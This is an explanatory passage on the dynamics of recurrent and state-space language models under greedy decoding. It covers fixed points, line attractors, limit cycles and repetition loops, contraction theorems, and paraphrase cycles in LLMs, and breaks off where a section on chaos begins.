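| Limit cycle | The state returns after p steps, and nearby orbits approach the same cycle | Exact return of the complete state, followed by a small disturbance | Periodic text over a drifting state, or a slow spiral into a fixed point |
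| Chaos | Bounded, irregular motion in which close orbits separate exponentially | A positive largest exponent after warm-up, stable over longer runs, and exponential separation of paired runs before saturation | A single token switch that separates two runs, or a long transient before a cycle |
| Drift out of the trained range | The norm or some coordinates keep moving past their values in training | Norm curves for each layer and head, continued well beyond the training length | A slow approach to a fixed point or cycle that lies within the trained range |

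## Fixed points, where the state stops changing

The same model can have different fixed points when it runs without input, reads a text or generates one. We can look for fixed points of the driven map only if the text repeats a single token, because a varied text keeps changing the state. The one-number model stays at 0 or 1 when it reads a constant token, but in the closed loop it moves from either state to 0.5, so neither is a fixed point there.

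### The token that holds the state in place

Under greedy decoding, a closed-loop fixed point consists of a state h\* and a token v such that

F(h\*, v) = h\*

v is the most probable token at h\*

At a fixed point, the model therefore repeats a single token until something outside the loop, such as a length limit, stops it. A model that repeats a whole sentence is not at a fixed point.

The readout can create or remove such points without changing the update. Suppose we swap the two tokens in the readout of the one-number model, so that it emits token 1 when h is at least 0.5 and token 0 otherwise.

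| Map | Condition | Original model | Tokens swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undriven | F(h\*, 0) = h\* | 0 | 0 |
| Driven by a constant token v | F(h\*, v) = h\* | 0 for token 0, 1 for token 1 | the same |
| Closed loop | F(h\*, v) = h\*, and the model emits v at h\* | none | 0 and 1 |

The swapped model prints 1 forever if it starts at 0.6 and 0 forever if it starts at 0.4, so the closed loop retains information about its starting state indefinitely. Text from outside would quickly erase that information. *The Cost of Long Memory* (2026) shows that if the update is a contraction for every input, the inputs alone eventually determine the state. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, likewise conclude that stable models cannot have long-term memory. Both results apply to the driven map, where the inputs come from outside. In the closed loop, each token the swapped model emits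 pushes the state further towards the point where it emits that token again.

### Where a linear layer comes to rest

Suppose a state-space layer reads the same token at every step, so that its decay α and the token's contribution b stay constant. The update is then h_t = αh_{t-1} + b. At rest, h\* = αh\* + b, which gives

h\* = b/(1 − α)

Subtracting h\* from both sides of the update shows how the state approaches it:

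h_t − h\* = α^t (h_0 − h\*)

Each token shrinks the distance between the state and the fixed point to α times its previous value, wherever the state starts. A larger α puts the fixed point further out and slows the approach to it.

| α | Resting state | Tokens until half the distance remains | Tokens until 1% remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2b | 1 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10b | 7 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100b | 69 | 458 |
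| 0.999 | 1,000b | 693 | 4,603 |

In *Rethinking Mamba-3 Integration Rules*, Chang, Tsai and colleagues (2026) derived the limit for a Mamba-3 head with constant parameters and no rotation. Under a constant input, the head's output settles at a value proportional to Δ(λ + α/(1 − α)), where Δ is the step size and λ is the head's weight on the current token. When λ = 1, this equals Δ/(1 − α), which has the same form as the limit above. In released models with 187 million to 1.5 billion parameters, they found early heads in which a token's weight falls to 37% in fewer than two tokens. They classed a head as long-horizon if this takes at least 64 tokens. If the same token kept repeating, a head that takes two tokens to reach 37% would come within 1% of its fixed point in about 9 tokens, and a head that takes 64 would do so in about 295.

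Other models have a similar spread of decay times. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) reports six heads whose memory falls to 37% in 1 to 3 tokens and nine that take from 5 to 322 tokens. The slowest would need about 1,500 repetitions of a token to come within 1% of rest. This estimate is uncertain because the model's decay depends on the input and was measured on ordinary text. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026), a language model with a learned decay factor for each head, has half-lives of about 7 to 15 tokens, so its heads would need about 47 to 100 repetitions to get equally close. After a few dozen repetitions, some heads may therefore have settled while others are still far from rest.

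In a stack of such layers, the lowest settles first. Its output then stops changing, so the layer above receives a constant input and settles too, and this repeats up to the top layer. If every decay stays below 1, a purely recurrent stack of this kind has exactly one resting state for each token. Its greedy closed loop can therefore have at most one fixed point per vocabulary token. To find them all, one could feed in each token repeatedly until the state stops changing, then check whether the model emits the same token again. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 1,500 repetitions of each, this would take about 75 million tokens. A hybrid model has no fixed points in this strict sense because its attention cache keeps growing, though its recurrent layers may settle.

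The Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.5 come to rest much closer in. Mia and Amini (2026), in *Forget Faster, Think Shorter*, describe their update, which in slightly different notation is

S_t = αS_{t-1}(I − βkkᵀ) + βukᵀ

Here the state S is a matrix, I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length 1 that determines where the layer writes, u is the content, and β is a write strength between 0 and 1. Before writing, the layer erases a share β of what it has stored under k. If we ignore the erasure, repeated writes add up to 1/(1 − α) times a single write. With the erasure, the resting state under a constant token is

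S\* = β/(1 − α(1 − β)) · ukᵀ

For α = 0.99 and β = 0.5, the factor in front of ukᵀ is 0.99, compared with 50 without erasure. This factor never exceeds 1, so a repeated token cannot accumulate in such a layer. Content stored in directions perpendicular to k is still multiplied by α at each token, which gives it a half-life of 69 tokens in this example.

### Feedback can make a resting state unstable

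Before language models, researchers studied the same self-consistency problem in networks that feed back a number instead of a token. In *Local Dynamics in Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Rivkind and Barak (2015) analysed networks with fixed random connections, where training changes only the output weights. To train such a network to hold an output A, one cuts the feedback loop and feeds in A itself, similar to teacher forcing. Once the state settles, one adjusts the output weights until the output equals A.

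When the loop closes, feeding back A produces A again, but the fixed point may be unstable. Suppose the value fed back is too high by ε, and the network settles on an output that is too high by Gε. The next round gives G²ε, so the error grows if the gain G exceeds 1. Rivkind and Barak showed that for large networks with a single target, a gain below 1 is both necessary and sufficient for stability. Networks of tanh units always meet this condition. Networks of rectified linear units, which output zero up to a threshold and rise in a straight line above it, never meet it if the threshold is positive. With several targets, a gain below 1 is no longer sufficient. In one example with three targets, the output oscillated around one of them with growing amplitude.

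Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2018), in *A geometrical analysis of global stability in trained feedback networks*, found that training can also create unintended stable fixed points, which bring the output to the wrong value from some starting states. Holding the output at the target during training can't reveal these points because it only tests states near the target. Training outside the loop can also make a network fail temporarily inside it. *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) found this when it compared two initially identical networks, one of which was trained outside the loop.

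Greedy decoding removes the instability that Rivkind and Barak describe, at least for small errors. A disturbance too small to change the most probable token does not change the next input. If a state is stable while the model reads v, and v is the most probable token by a clear margin, the closed-loop fixed point is stable too. The margin limits how large a disturbance the fixed point can withstand. Unintended fixed points remain possible, and each would appear in the text as an endlessly repeated token.

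### Several fixed points can store a choice

Fixed points can also serve as memory, because the state stays at them. An update with a nonlinear function such as tanh can have several fixed points for the same input. For example, a single unit with the update h_t = tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t) and no input has stable fixed points at about 0.96 and −0.96 and an unstable one at 0. If the state is at −0.96, an input of 2 at one step moves it to 0.08, and it then climbs to 0.96 and stays there. An input of 1 moves it only to −0.72, and it returns to −0.96. The unit therefore stores one bit, which weak inputs don't change unless several arrive in quick succession.

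Sussillo and Barak's network for remembering three bits uses the same principle, with eight stable states. According to a review, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), networks trained on the same task tend to develop the same arrangement of fixed points even when their weights differ widely. *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (2021) describes a preliminary training phase that increases the number of stable states a network can reach, after which the network learns better.

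### A line of fixed points can store a running total

Some quantities vary along a continuous scale. To judge whether a review is favourable, for example, a network can add up evidence word by word. Its state must then move when a word carries evidence and otherwise stay where it is. A line attractor, which is a line of fixed points, makes this possible because it attracts the state from the sides but lets it rest anywhere along the line.

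Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues reported such lines in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They trained four architectures to classify texts as positive or negative: the plain recurrent network, the LSTM, the gated recurrent unit (GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM) and the update gate RNN. The data were 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For each combination of architecture and dataset, they analysed the network that did best on validation data.

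In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in the state. When the LSTM ran without input from states it had visited before, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps. A search with zero input found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve, which ran in the direction the readout uses to separate positive from negative reviews. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state one way along the curve, words such as "horrible" pushed it the other way, and neutral words had little effect.

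The eigenvalues show how long the total lasts. Disturbances along the curve had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two slowest directions had time constants of about 100. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by the end of one, the direction along the curve would retain about 84% of the first word's contribution, while a direction with a time constant of 100 would retain about 17%.

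The results were similar for nearly all combinations of architecture and data, though the plain network trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation. Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that the networks mostly count positive and negative words. The accuracies support this, since a classifier that ignores word order reached 93.4% on Yelp, against 95.1% for the LSTM and 95.8% for the GRU. On IMDB it reached 88.5%, higher than all four recurrent networks.

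Counting does not explain how a network handles "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* studied a GRU on an artificial task in which "not" affected the next four words and "extremely" only the next one. The GRU again had a line of slow points, with one eigenvalue close to 1. The effects of the two modifiers corresponded to other eigenvalues, for directions in which changes to the state decay quickly. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes a general pattern in which the fixed points for N classes form a simplex of N − 1 dimensions, so three classes give a triangle instead of a line.

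These lines exist in the undriven map, where the network receives no input. But the average word embedding in the sentiment networks was almost zero, so running without input is similar to reading a series of uninformative words. In a text generator, each emitted word could push the state along the line again, so the total could change even if every point on the line were an exact fixed point.

### Why trained networks only approximate a line

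A line of fixed points exists only when the parameters have exactly the right values. In the update h_t = ah_{t-1}, every state is a fixed point if a is exactly 1. With a = 0.999, only 0 is fixed and every other state drifts towards it, while with a = 1.001 they drift away. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) found in *Back to the Continuous Attractor* that almost any small change destroys a line or ring of fixed points, but usually leaves a curve along which the state moves very slowly. In a six-neuron model of how fruit flies represent heading, random changes to the weights left between 2 and 12 isolated fixed points on such a ring.

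They also trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs with 64, 128 or 256 units to remember an angle, adding noise to the states during training. Every trained network had a ring of states along which the state moved slowly. The ring usually contained isolated stable fixed points and saddles, and less often limit cycles. The networks typically remembered the angle well for the 256 steps used in training. The average error after t steps is at most t times the highest speed along the ring, so a highest speed of 0.0001 radians per step limits the average error to 0.026 radians after 256 steps. If the network runs much longer, each remembered angle drifts to a nearby stable point, and the final error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points.

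The speed of the drift depends on the architecture. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) reports maximum drift speeds of about 0.001 to 0.0001, across different random seeds and network sizes, in a network that divides each unit's activity by a measure of the activity around it. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) gives a condition for the slow curve in a decision-making network to survive small changes in the network's input parameters. The fixed points at the ends of the curve must remain hyperbolic, meaning that no disturbance near them is exactly neutral.

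### What small GRU networks can do

Jordan, Sokół and Park (2021), in *Gated Recurrent Units Viewed Through the Lens of Continuous Time Dynamical Systems*, catalogued the behaviour of GRUs with one or two units and no input. A GRU updates its state by

h_t = (1 − z) ⊙ tanh(U(r ⊙ h_{t-1}) + b) + z ⊙ h_{t-1}

The update gate z determines how much of the old state carries over, and the reset gate r determines how much of it enters the new candidate state. Both gates have entries between 0 and 1.

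A single unit has either one stable state or two stable states with an unstable one between them. The second stable state appears through a saddle-node bifurcation, in which a gradual change in the weights creates a stable and an unstable fixed point together. If two independent units each have two stable states, together they have four stable states and nine fixed points in total. Jordan and colleagues found up to 11 fixed points, five of them stable, with the reset gate in use.

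Two units can also oscillate. In one example, U rotated the state and multiplied it by 3. At a rotation angle of 60 degrees, the state spiralled into a fixed point at 0. When the angle was reduced to about 47 degrees, the fixed point became unstable and a limit cycle formed around it, which is called an Andronov–Hopf bifurcation. At still smaller angles, new fixed points replaced the cycle. In a second network, the limit cycle existed only over a narrow range of one bias. The network had a stable fixed point when the bias was 0.051 and a limit cycle when it was 0.0535, but the cycle was gone at 0.0542. Between the last two values, the cycle grew until it touched a saddle, which is called a homoclinic bifurcation.

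Jordan and colleagues then tested which behaviours two-unit GRUs could learn. Each network trained on 667 series and had to predict the next 29 steps of a target system from one starting observation, without further input. The two-unit GRUs learned a limit cycle, but they approximated a line attractor only over a short interval and failed to learn a ring attractor, producing a few isolated fixed points instead. Networks with 4, 8 and 16 units fitted the ring better. Later experiments by Ságodi and colleagues suggest that this is because a large GRU can approximate a ring attractor closely enough for the length of the task without having an exact one.

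The analysis treats the GRU as a continuous-time system. Its fixed points are the same as those of the ordinary token-by-token GRU, but their stability can differ. In the rotation example at 60 degrees, with both gates at 0.5, the Jacobian of the token-by-token update at 0 has a spectral radius of 1.09, so the state spirals away from 0, whereas in continuous time it spirals toward 0.

A large GRU can reproduce any behaviour in the catalogue of two-unit networks if the weights between one pair of its units and the rest are zero. A network of fifty such pairs, each with five stable states, would have about 10^35 stable states. Studying two-unit networks cannot reveal which of these behaviours training on text would produce. Two-unit networks also cannot be chaotic in continuous time, because chaos then requires at least three dimensions. Jordan and colleagues consider this variety of behaviour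 useful for modelling the brain, whereas Laurent and von Brecht proposed a simplified gated network that excludes it.

*Theory of Gating in Recurrent Neural Networks* analysed a large continuous-time network similar to the GRU. When its update gates were close to fully open or fully closed, the network had marginally stable states across a range of settings, without the fine-tuning that a line attractor normally requires. The theory also predicts an abrupt transition to chaos, which its authors expect in GRUs too.

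## Limit cycles, where state and text repeat

When the one-number model starts at 0.2, its state ends up alternating between 1/3 and 2/3. To derive these values, let a be the state that emits token 1 and b the state that emits token 0. A two-step cycle requires b = 0.5a + 0.5 and a = 0.5b. Substituting the first equation into the second gives a = 0.25a + 0.25, so a is 1/3 and b is 2/3. Every two steps reduce the distance to the cycle to a quarter of its previous value, and every start between 0 and 1 leads to the cycle.

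Trained language models also often end up in loops when they decode greedily. For simple recurrent layers, contraction explains much more about these loops than a common explanation, which is that a computer has only finitely many states. The finite number of states doesn't explain why the loops are so short.

### Finitely many states

Suppose a generator has N possible complete states and a fixed rule that leads from each state to the next. After N steps it has visited N + 1 states, counting the start, so at least two are identical. If the states at step s and a later step t are identical, everything after step t repeats what came after step s, because the rule depends only on the current state. From step s on, the orbit is periodic, with a period of at most N.

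Pakniyat concludes that repetitive looping in transformers with a bounded context follows directly from their being deterministic and having finitely many states. The same argument applies to greedy recurrent models with finite-precision states.

However, N is so large that the proof says almost nothing about real texts. For comparison, take a random map, in which each state's successor is an independent random choice among all N states. From a random start, such a map leads to a cycle with an average length of about

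√(πN/8)

A plain network with 300 units has about 10^2799 possible states if each unit is a 32-bit number between −1 and 1. A random map on that many states would have cycles of about 10^1399 tokens, and one on the full context windows of GPT-2 would have cycles of about 10^2407 tokens. No one would ever see text repeat after that many tokens, so something must make the map very different from a random one to produce the loops people do see.

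The proof also does not apply to loops that a transformer enters before its context window is full, because no context can occur twice until then. An example is a loop that GPT-2 enters after 200 tokens, when most of its 1,024-token window is still empty.

### Greedy decoding of a contracting layer

In a model with a single recurrent layer whose update is a contraction for every token, two states always move closer together when updated with the same token. Greedy decoding divides the state space into regions, one for each token that the model can emit. If the readout is linear, the boundaries between regions are flat, because they consist of states where two linear scores are equal. The closed loop is a piecewise contraction, which applies a single contraction inside each region and a different one once the state crosses a boundary. The one-number model is an example with two regions, which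 meet at 0.5.

A single contraction has one fixed point, which attracts every orbit. A piecewise contraction can have several cycles, but usually nothing more complicated. Nogueira, Pires and Rosales (2014) proved this for states that consist of one number in *Piecewise contractions defined by iterated function systems*. Given n contractions of an interval, for almost every choice of the thresholds between them, there are between 1 and n periodic orbits, and every orbit approaches one of them. "Almost every" means that thresholds picked at random have this property with probability one. Their earlier paper, *Asymptotically periodic piecewise contractions of the interval* (2013), also needed to assume that the contractions map the interval to non-overlapping sets, which the updates of a language model need not do.

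The 2014 theorem requires each contraction to map the interval strictly inside itself. This holds for the one-number model if we let its state range over a slightly wider interval, such as −0.1 to 1.1. With two tokens, the model can then have at most two periodic orbits. The original model has one, and the version with swapped tokens has two, which are the fixed points at 0 and 1.

We can see what "almost every" means by moving the threshold. Suppose the model emits token 1 whenever h is below a threshold c.

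| Threshold c | Repeating text | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 1, 1, 0 | 3 |

The state alternates between 1/3 and 2/3 for every threshold c above 1/3 and up to 2/3. In general, the range of thresholds that gives a particular cycle of period p has length 1/(2^p − 1), so each long cycle occurs only within a very narrow range. Fewer than 1% of thresholds give a period above 10. A 64-bit version of this model has more than 10^18 possible states, so contraction explains its short cycles far better than the finite number of states does.

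After rescaling, this family of models is the same as the contracted rotations that *Multi-dimensional piecewise contractions are asymptotically periodic* (Gaivão and Pires, 2024) uses as its standard example. As c rises from 0 to 1, the share of 1s in the text rises continuously from 0 to 1, so it passes through irrational values. A periodic text has a rational share of 1s, so at a threshold where the share is irrational, the text never repeats and the state moves over a Cantor set, an infinite set of points with gaps at every scale. There are infinitely many such thresholds, but their total length is zero. The motion at these thresholds is not chaotic, because the derivative is still 0.5 at every step, which gives a Lyapunov exponent of −0.693.

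### More dimensions and more layers

*Piecewise contractions are asymptotically periodic* (Bruin and Deane, 2009) proves a similar result for states with two coordinates. Each region has its own update, which rotates and shrinks the state around a centre. That centre is the point where the state would come to rest if the model read the same token forever. For any fixed regions and any rotations and shrinking factors, almost every choice of centres gives finitely many attracting periodic orbits, and every state approaches one of them. A rotating pair of coordinates in a Mamba-3 head has updates of this form if the coefficients depend only on the token. Bruin and Deane mention generalisations to more dimensions but do not prove them, because the geometry becomes technical.

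Gaivão and Pires study systems, in any number of dimensions, where flat boundaries divide the states into regions and each region has its own update, a linear map plus a constant. They assume that each update is a contraction, sends different states to different places, and maps the allowed set of states into the interior of that set. They prove that, for almost every position of the boundaries, every orbit that never lands exactly on a boundary approaches one of finitely many cycles.

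This fits a greedy linear layer well with two tokens but not with more, because the theorem lets each boundary shift independently. In a language model, the boundary between tokens u and v depends on the difference between their biases. A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens has about 1.3 billion pairs, and so as many potential boundaries, but only 50,256 independent differences between biases. Real readouts are therefore a vanishingly small fraction of the arrangements the theorem covers, and all of them could in principle be exceptions. *Piecewise contractions* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion, but its sense of "typical" is topological and cannot be directly interpreted as a probability. A higher-dimensional version of Bruin and Deane's theorem would suit language models better, because it would keep the regions fixed and vary what each token writes into the state.

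The proofs share one idea. If two runs emit the same n tokens, the distance between their states shrinks to at most λ^n times its original value, where λ is the contraction factor. After n steps, the possible states therefore lie in small balls, one for each n-token text the model can produce. If the number of such texts grows more slowly than exponentially, the balls soon cover so little space that a typical boundary misses all of them. From then on, the orbit stays at least a fixed distance from every boundary. It eventually returns very close to an earlier state, and because no boundary lies between the two states or between their successors, the same tokens follow both. The updates between the two visits then map a small ball into itself and shrink it, so the ball contains a state on an attracting cycle.

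How much of this applies to a real model depends on the model's update. A plain tanh network contracts if the largest singular value of W is below 1, but ordinary training does not enforce this. An LSTM can also fail to contract. A linear state-space layer with decays below 1 contracts when it reads the token embeddings directly.

In a stack of state-space layers, the upper layers receive inputs that depend on the states below, so the updates are no longer linear and the boundaries between tokens are curved. The whole stack may still contract for each token if we measure distance in a way that gives the lower layers much more weight. But in ordinary distance, a disturbance in a low layer can grow on its way up and change the emitted token before it dies out. Gaivão and Pires give a general criterion that also covers curved boundaries, but using it requires showing that the number of possible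 texts grows slowly enough, which is hard for a model with several layers and a large vocabulary. The theorems do not apply to hybrid models, because the attention cache grows with every token.

### Periodic text and periodic states

Once the text has become periodic, we no longer need these theorems to find out what a contracting state does. Suppose the tokens v_1, …, v_p repeat forever, and write F_v for the update that reads token v. One full repetition changes the state by the combined map

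S = F_{v_p} ∘ … ∘ F_{v_1}

Each of the p updates reduces the distance between any two states to at most λ times its previous value, so S reduces it to at most λ^p times. If we apply S again and again, the steps h → S(h) shrink at least as fast as a geometric series, and the state converges to some h\* with S(h\*) = h\*. There can be only one such state, because S would bring two of them closer together while leaving both where they are. After k repetitions,

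‖h_{kp} − h\*‖ ≤ λ^{kp} ‖h_0 − h\*‖

The state therefore approaches a single orbit of p states, wherever it starts. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove the same in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* for any region that the state never leaves and in which the update contracts. In the one-number model, the tokens 1, 0 give S(h) = 0.25h + 0.25, whose fixed point is 1/3.

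The state can take much longer to converge to a cycle than the text takes to start repeating. If the loop is a ten-token sentence, a layer with a decay of 0.99 per token needs 46 repetitions to come within 1% of the cycle, and one with a decay of 0.999 needs about 460.

The converse seems obvious, because under greedy decoding a periodic state always produces periodic text. But periodic text does not guarantee that the closed loop has a periodic orbit at all, even when every update is a contraction. Bruin and Deane give an example with one number:

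f(x) = x/2 + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2, and x/2 + 1/4 otherwise

From 3/4 the orbit goes to 5/8, 9/16, 17/32 and so on, approaching 1/2 from above. If each of the two formulas stands for a token, the text repeats the same token forever. Yet 1/2 is not a fixed point, because the other formula applies there and sends it back to 3/4. The map has no periodic orbit. In a language model, this would mean that the most probable and second most probable tokens get ever closer to a tie as the loop continues. A perfect tie in the limit requires an exact coincidence, but near-ties are possible, and they determine how fragile a loop is.

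### The margin that keeps a loop going

Whether a small disturbance can break a loop depends on the gap between the most probable token and its rivals. Let v be the token that the model emits at some state on the cycle, let u be a rival, and let m be the difference between their logits. With a linear readout, v's score is w_v · h plus a constant, and u's is w_u · h plus another. A disturbance δ changes the gap by at most ‖w_v − w_u‖ ‖δ‖, so v still wins as long as

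‖δ‖ < m / ‖w_v − w_u‖

The smallest value of the right-hand side, over all rivals and all states on the cycle, is a safe radius for the loop. If the update is a contraction, a disturbance that starts smaller than this radius keeps shrinking, so it never changes a token and the run returns to the same cycle. A margin of m means the emitted token is e^m times as likely as its rival, so probabilities of 90% and 5% give a margin of about 2.9.

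In the one-number model with the threshold at 0.5, both states on the cycle are 1/6 away from the threshold. With the threshold at 0.7, the five-token cycle passes through a state of about 0.7097, so a disturbance of 0.01 can change a token.

The same calculation shows why a loop may break after many repetitions. Suppose most of a state has settled, but one head has a decay of 0.999. After 100 repetitions of a ten-token sentence, that head's distance from its final cycle is still 37% of what it was at the start. If the head's remaining drift keeps narrowing the margin between a repeated token and another token, the text may repeat perfectly 100 times and then change. In a contracting recurrent model, the margins eventually settle along with the state, but in a transformer each repetition adds to the context, so the margins can keep changing for as long as the text grows.

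### Loops in networks trained on a novel

To test whether trained recurrent networks loop, Vakilipourtakalou and Mou trained a plain recurrent network and an LSTM on *Anna Karenina*, a text of about 400,000 words, keeping a fifth of it for validation. Both networks had 300 hidden units and 500-dimensional embeddings. On the validation text, the plain network reached a perplexity of 139 and the LSTM 108. A perplexity of 139 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 139 equally likely words, so these are modest language models.

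Before training and after every ten passes through the training text, they made about 15,000 greedy runs of each network from different starting words. Each run lasted 2,000 to 20,000 words. They checked the period they found over another 2,000 to 40,000 words, which covered about ten repetitions in the setting with the longest periods.

| Average period, in words | Untrained | 10 passes | 20 passes | 30 passes | 40 passes |
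|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 4 | 39 | 234 | 182 | 101 |
| LSTM | 3 | 27 | 2,408 | 3,713 | 4,018 |

Every run ended in a loop. The LSTM's loops became much longer with training, while the plain network's were longest after 20 passes and then became shorter.

These periods are tiny compared with the number of possible states. A random map with about 41 million states would have cycles of 4,018 words on average, and 26 bits can distinguish that many states. The LSTM's state consists of 600 numbers, so even the longest loops are evidence that greedy generation uses very little of the available state space. Contraction would explain this, but Vakilipourtakalou and Mou did not measure whether their networks' updates contract.

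The table contains less independent evidence than 15,000 runs might suggest, since many starting words may lead to the same loop. The paper gives the average period but not the number of distinct loops. Both networks were also trained on a single novel.

In a second experiment, Vakilipourtakalou and Mou started the networks from random states and set the input to zero. This gives the undriven map, where the emitted words don't affect the state. Every run of both networks ended up repeating a single word, and plots showed the hidden states approaching a single point. Vakilipourtakalou and Mou suggest that feeding words back makes the periods longer because each word is a discrete choice that moves the state elsewhere. Similarly, the one-number model shrinks to 0 without input and alternates between two states when it receives its own tokens as input.

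### Do periodic words rule out chaos?

Vakilipourtakalou and Mou conclude that recurrent networks are not chaotic in realistic use. However, they measured the period of the words, while chaos is a property of the state. They acknowledge that periodic text is necessary but not sufficient for a periodic state, and they rely on plots to argue that the state is periodic too.

The inference can fail in a simple model. For example, we can add a second number to the one-number model and have each update double it and discard the whole-number part. If the readout ignores this second number, the text still alternates between 1 and 0, but the complete state is chaotic. This can also happen with a real readout that uses the whole state, as long as the irregular part is too weak to change which word is most probable.

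If the update contracts, periodic words imply that the state approaches a periodic orbit, by the argument above, but neither the plain network nor the LSTM is guaranteed to contract. The plots are good evidence for the runs they show, but those runs had periods of 3 to 26 words, much shorter than the LSTM's average period of 4,018 words after training. A plot of two principal components can also miss motion in the other directions. One could test whether the state approaches a periodic orbit by comparing the full state at each word with the state one period later, or by multiplying the Jacobians around the loop.

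The inference is weakest for the runs without input. In those runs, the state evolves on its own and the words are only read from it, so the state can move irregularly forever while producing the same word. Repeating one word is therefore poor evidence of a fixed point, and the claim depends on the plots. Laurent and von Brecht found chaos in a trained LSTM without input, and chaotic behaviour with certain weights from earlier work was replicated by Vakilipourtakalou and Mou, who attribute the difference to special weights.

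They also observe that the better networks had longer periods, and conjecture that training should encourage chaos so that networks avoid loops. However, a longer period does not require chaos. In the one-number model, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the period from 2 to 5 without changing the Lyapunov exponent.

### Useful cycles in game-playing networks

Loops are usually a failure in generated text, but they can help recurrent networks that act in an environment. Li and colleagues trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba models to solve mazes and play simple video games. In the maze task, the network sees only the 3 × 3 block of squares around it on a 10 × 10 grid. When it reaches the goal, it returns to the start but keeps its hidden state, so it can learn the layout during the first few attempts without any change to its weights.

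After the networks found a good route, their hidden states settled into closed loops with a period of one attempt. The loops attracted nearby states. When Li and colleagues ran pairs of slightly different copies for 1,000 steps, the distance between the copies typically shrank in trained networks and grew in untrained ones. The networks took longer to recover from disturbances in two games with many moving opponents or prey, where successive attempts differ more.

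They also tested whether the hidden state on the cycle helps the network. They placed states from an optimal cycle into the network, keeping only the directions most closely related to its route and randomising the rest. The network then usually settled on the best route after about 50 steps instead of about 250. When they randomised those directions and kept the others, the advantage disappeared. In this setting, the cycle stores a solution that the network has found.

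The loop here runs through the environment, because the network's action changes what it sees, and each return to the start supplies part of the repetition from outside. A text generator has no such environment, and its next input is the token it has just emitted. In both cases, though, a cycle lasts only if the network's outputs produce the inputs that sustain it. Li and colleagues recorded the observations from one successful cycle and played them repeatedly to networks started from 100,000 random hidden states. Many of the orbits were stable, with the state returning to within about 10⁻⁵ of its earlier value, but most of these produced the wrong actions. Li and colleagues call them "ghost orbits", because the cycle would break as soon as the network's own actions determined what it saw. A language model could likewise have a stable periodic state while it reads a repeated sentence, and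 still continue with something else when it starts to generate.

The ghost orbits show that the networks contract at most within separate regions of the state space. If the update had been a contraction everywhere, the same repeated observations would have led all 100,000 states to one orbit, but the states ended up on many. Li and colleagues' other evidence for contraction is weaker than the paired runs. They compute eigenvalues along the cycle of a GRU, but they use a continuous-time formula for a plain tanh network and ignore the input. A negative real part in that formula does not guarantee that disturbances shrink from one discrete step to the next.

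### Cycles across separate calls

Loops also appear when a model repeatedly rewrites its own output. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked eight models to paraphrase English sentences 15 times in a row. In each round the model produced ten candidates, and the most probable one became the input for the next round. The paraphrases tended to alternate between two groups of similar sentences, so each one resembled the paraphrase from two rounds earlier more than the previous one.

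Each round is a new call with no state from the previous one, so this is a cycle of texts rather than a limit cycle in the token loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the alternation to the task. If B is a good paraphrase of A, A is usually a good paraphrase of B, and the model has no record of having already written A. They found similar alternation when models repeatedly polished a text or translated it back and forth. When they showed the model the previous version as well as the current one and asked for a text that differed from both, the cycle grew to three steps.

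Their score for two-step repetition is 1 minus the average edit distance between texts two rounds apart, with the distance running from 0 for identical texts to 1 for completely different ones. It was 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. At 0.60, texts two rounds apart still differed by 0.40 on average, so this is only a loose cycle. The score also does not distinguish a two-step cycle from a fixed point, because a text that never changes scores 1. You can see the alternation only if you compare all pairs of rounds.

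The cycles were hard to break. Switching between several prompts or between four different models did not remove them. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. Raising the temperature made the versions differ more, but they kept alternating until the text became nonsense.

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, used a stricter test that counts a sentence as repeated only if it is exactly the same. With greedy decoding, most chains soon reached a fixed point or a short cycle. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue." With sampling, the chains were much more varied. In 500-round runs of GPT-4o-mini from 150 starting sentences in each of three collections, 66% to 76% of the chains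 were still producing new sentences in the last 50 rounds. Only 5% to 11% were down to three or fewer different sentences by then.

The difference between the two studies comes largely from how they choose and compare texts. Wang and colleagues passed on the most probable candidate, which is closer to greedy decoding, and counted similar wording as a partial return. In the sampled chains, Geng and colleagues drew one version at random and required an exact match. Length also matters. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite whole paragraphs, the complete paragraph rarely recurred within 50 rounds, although individual sentences often did.

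## Chaos and sensitivity to small changes

Vakilipourtakalou and Mou concluded that recurrent networks are not chaotic in practice. This seems to contradict Laurent and von Brecht, who had found chaos in a trained LSTM four years earlier. Much of the disagreement arises because the two teams ran different maps. Even without chaos, a small change can have a large effect if it alters a token.

### A strange attractor in a two-unit LSTM

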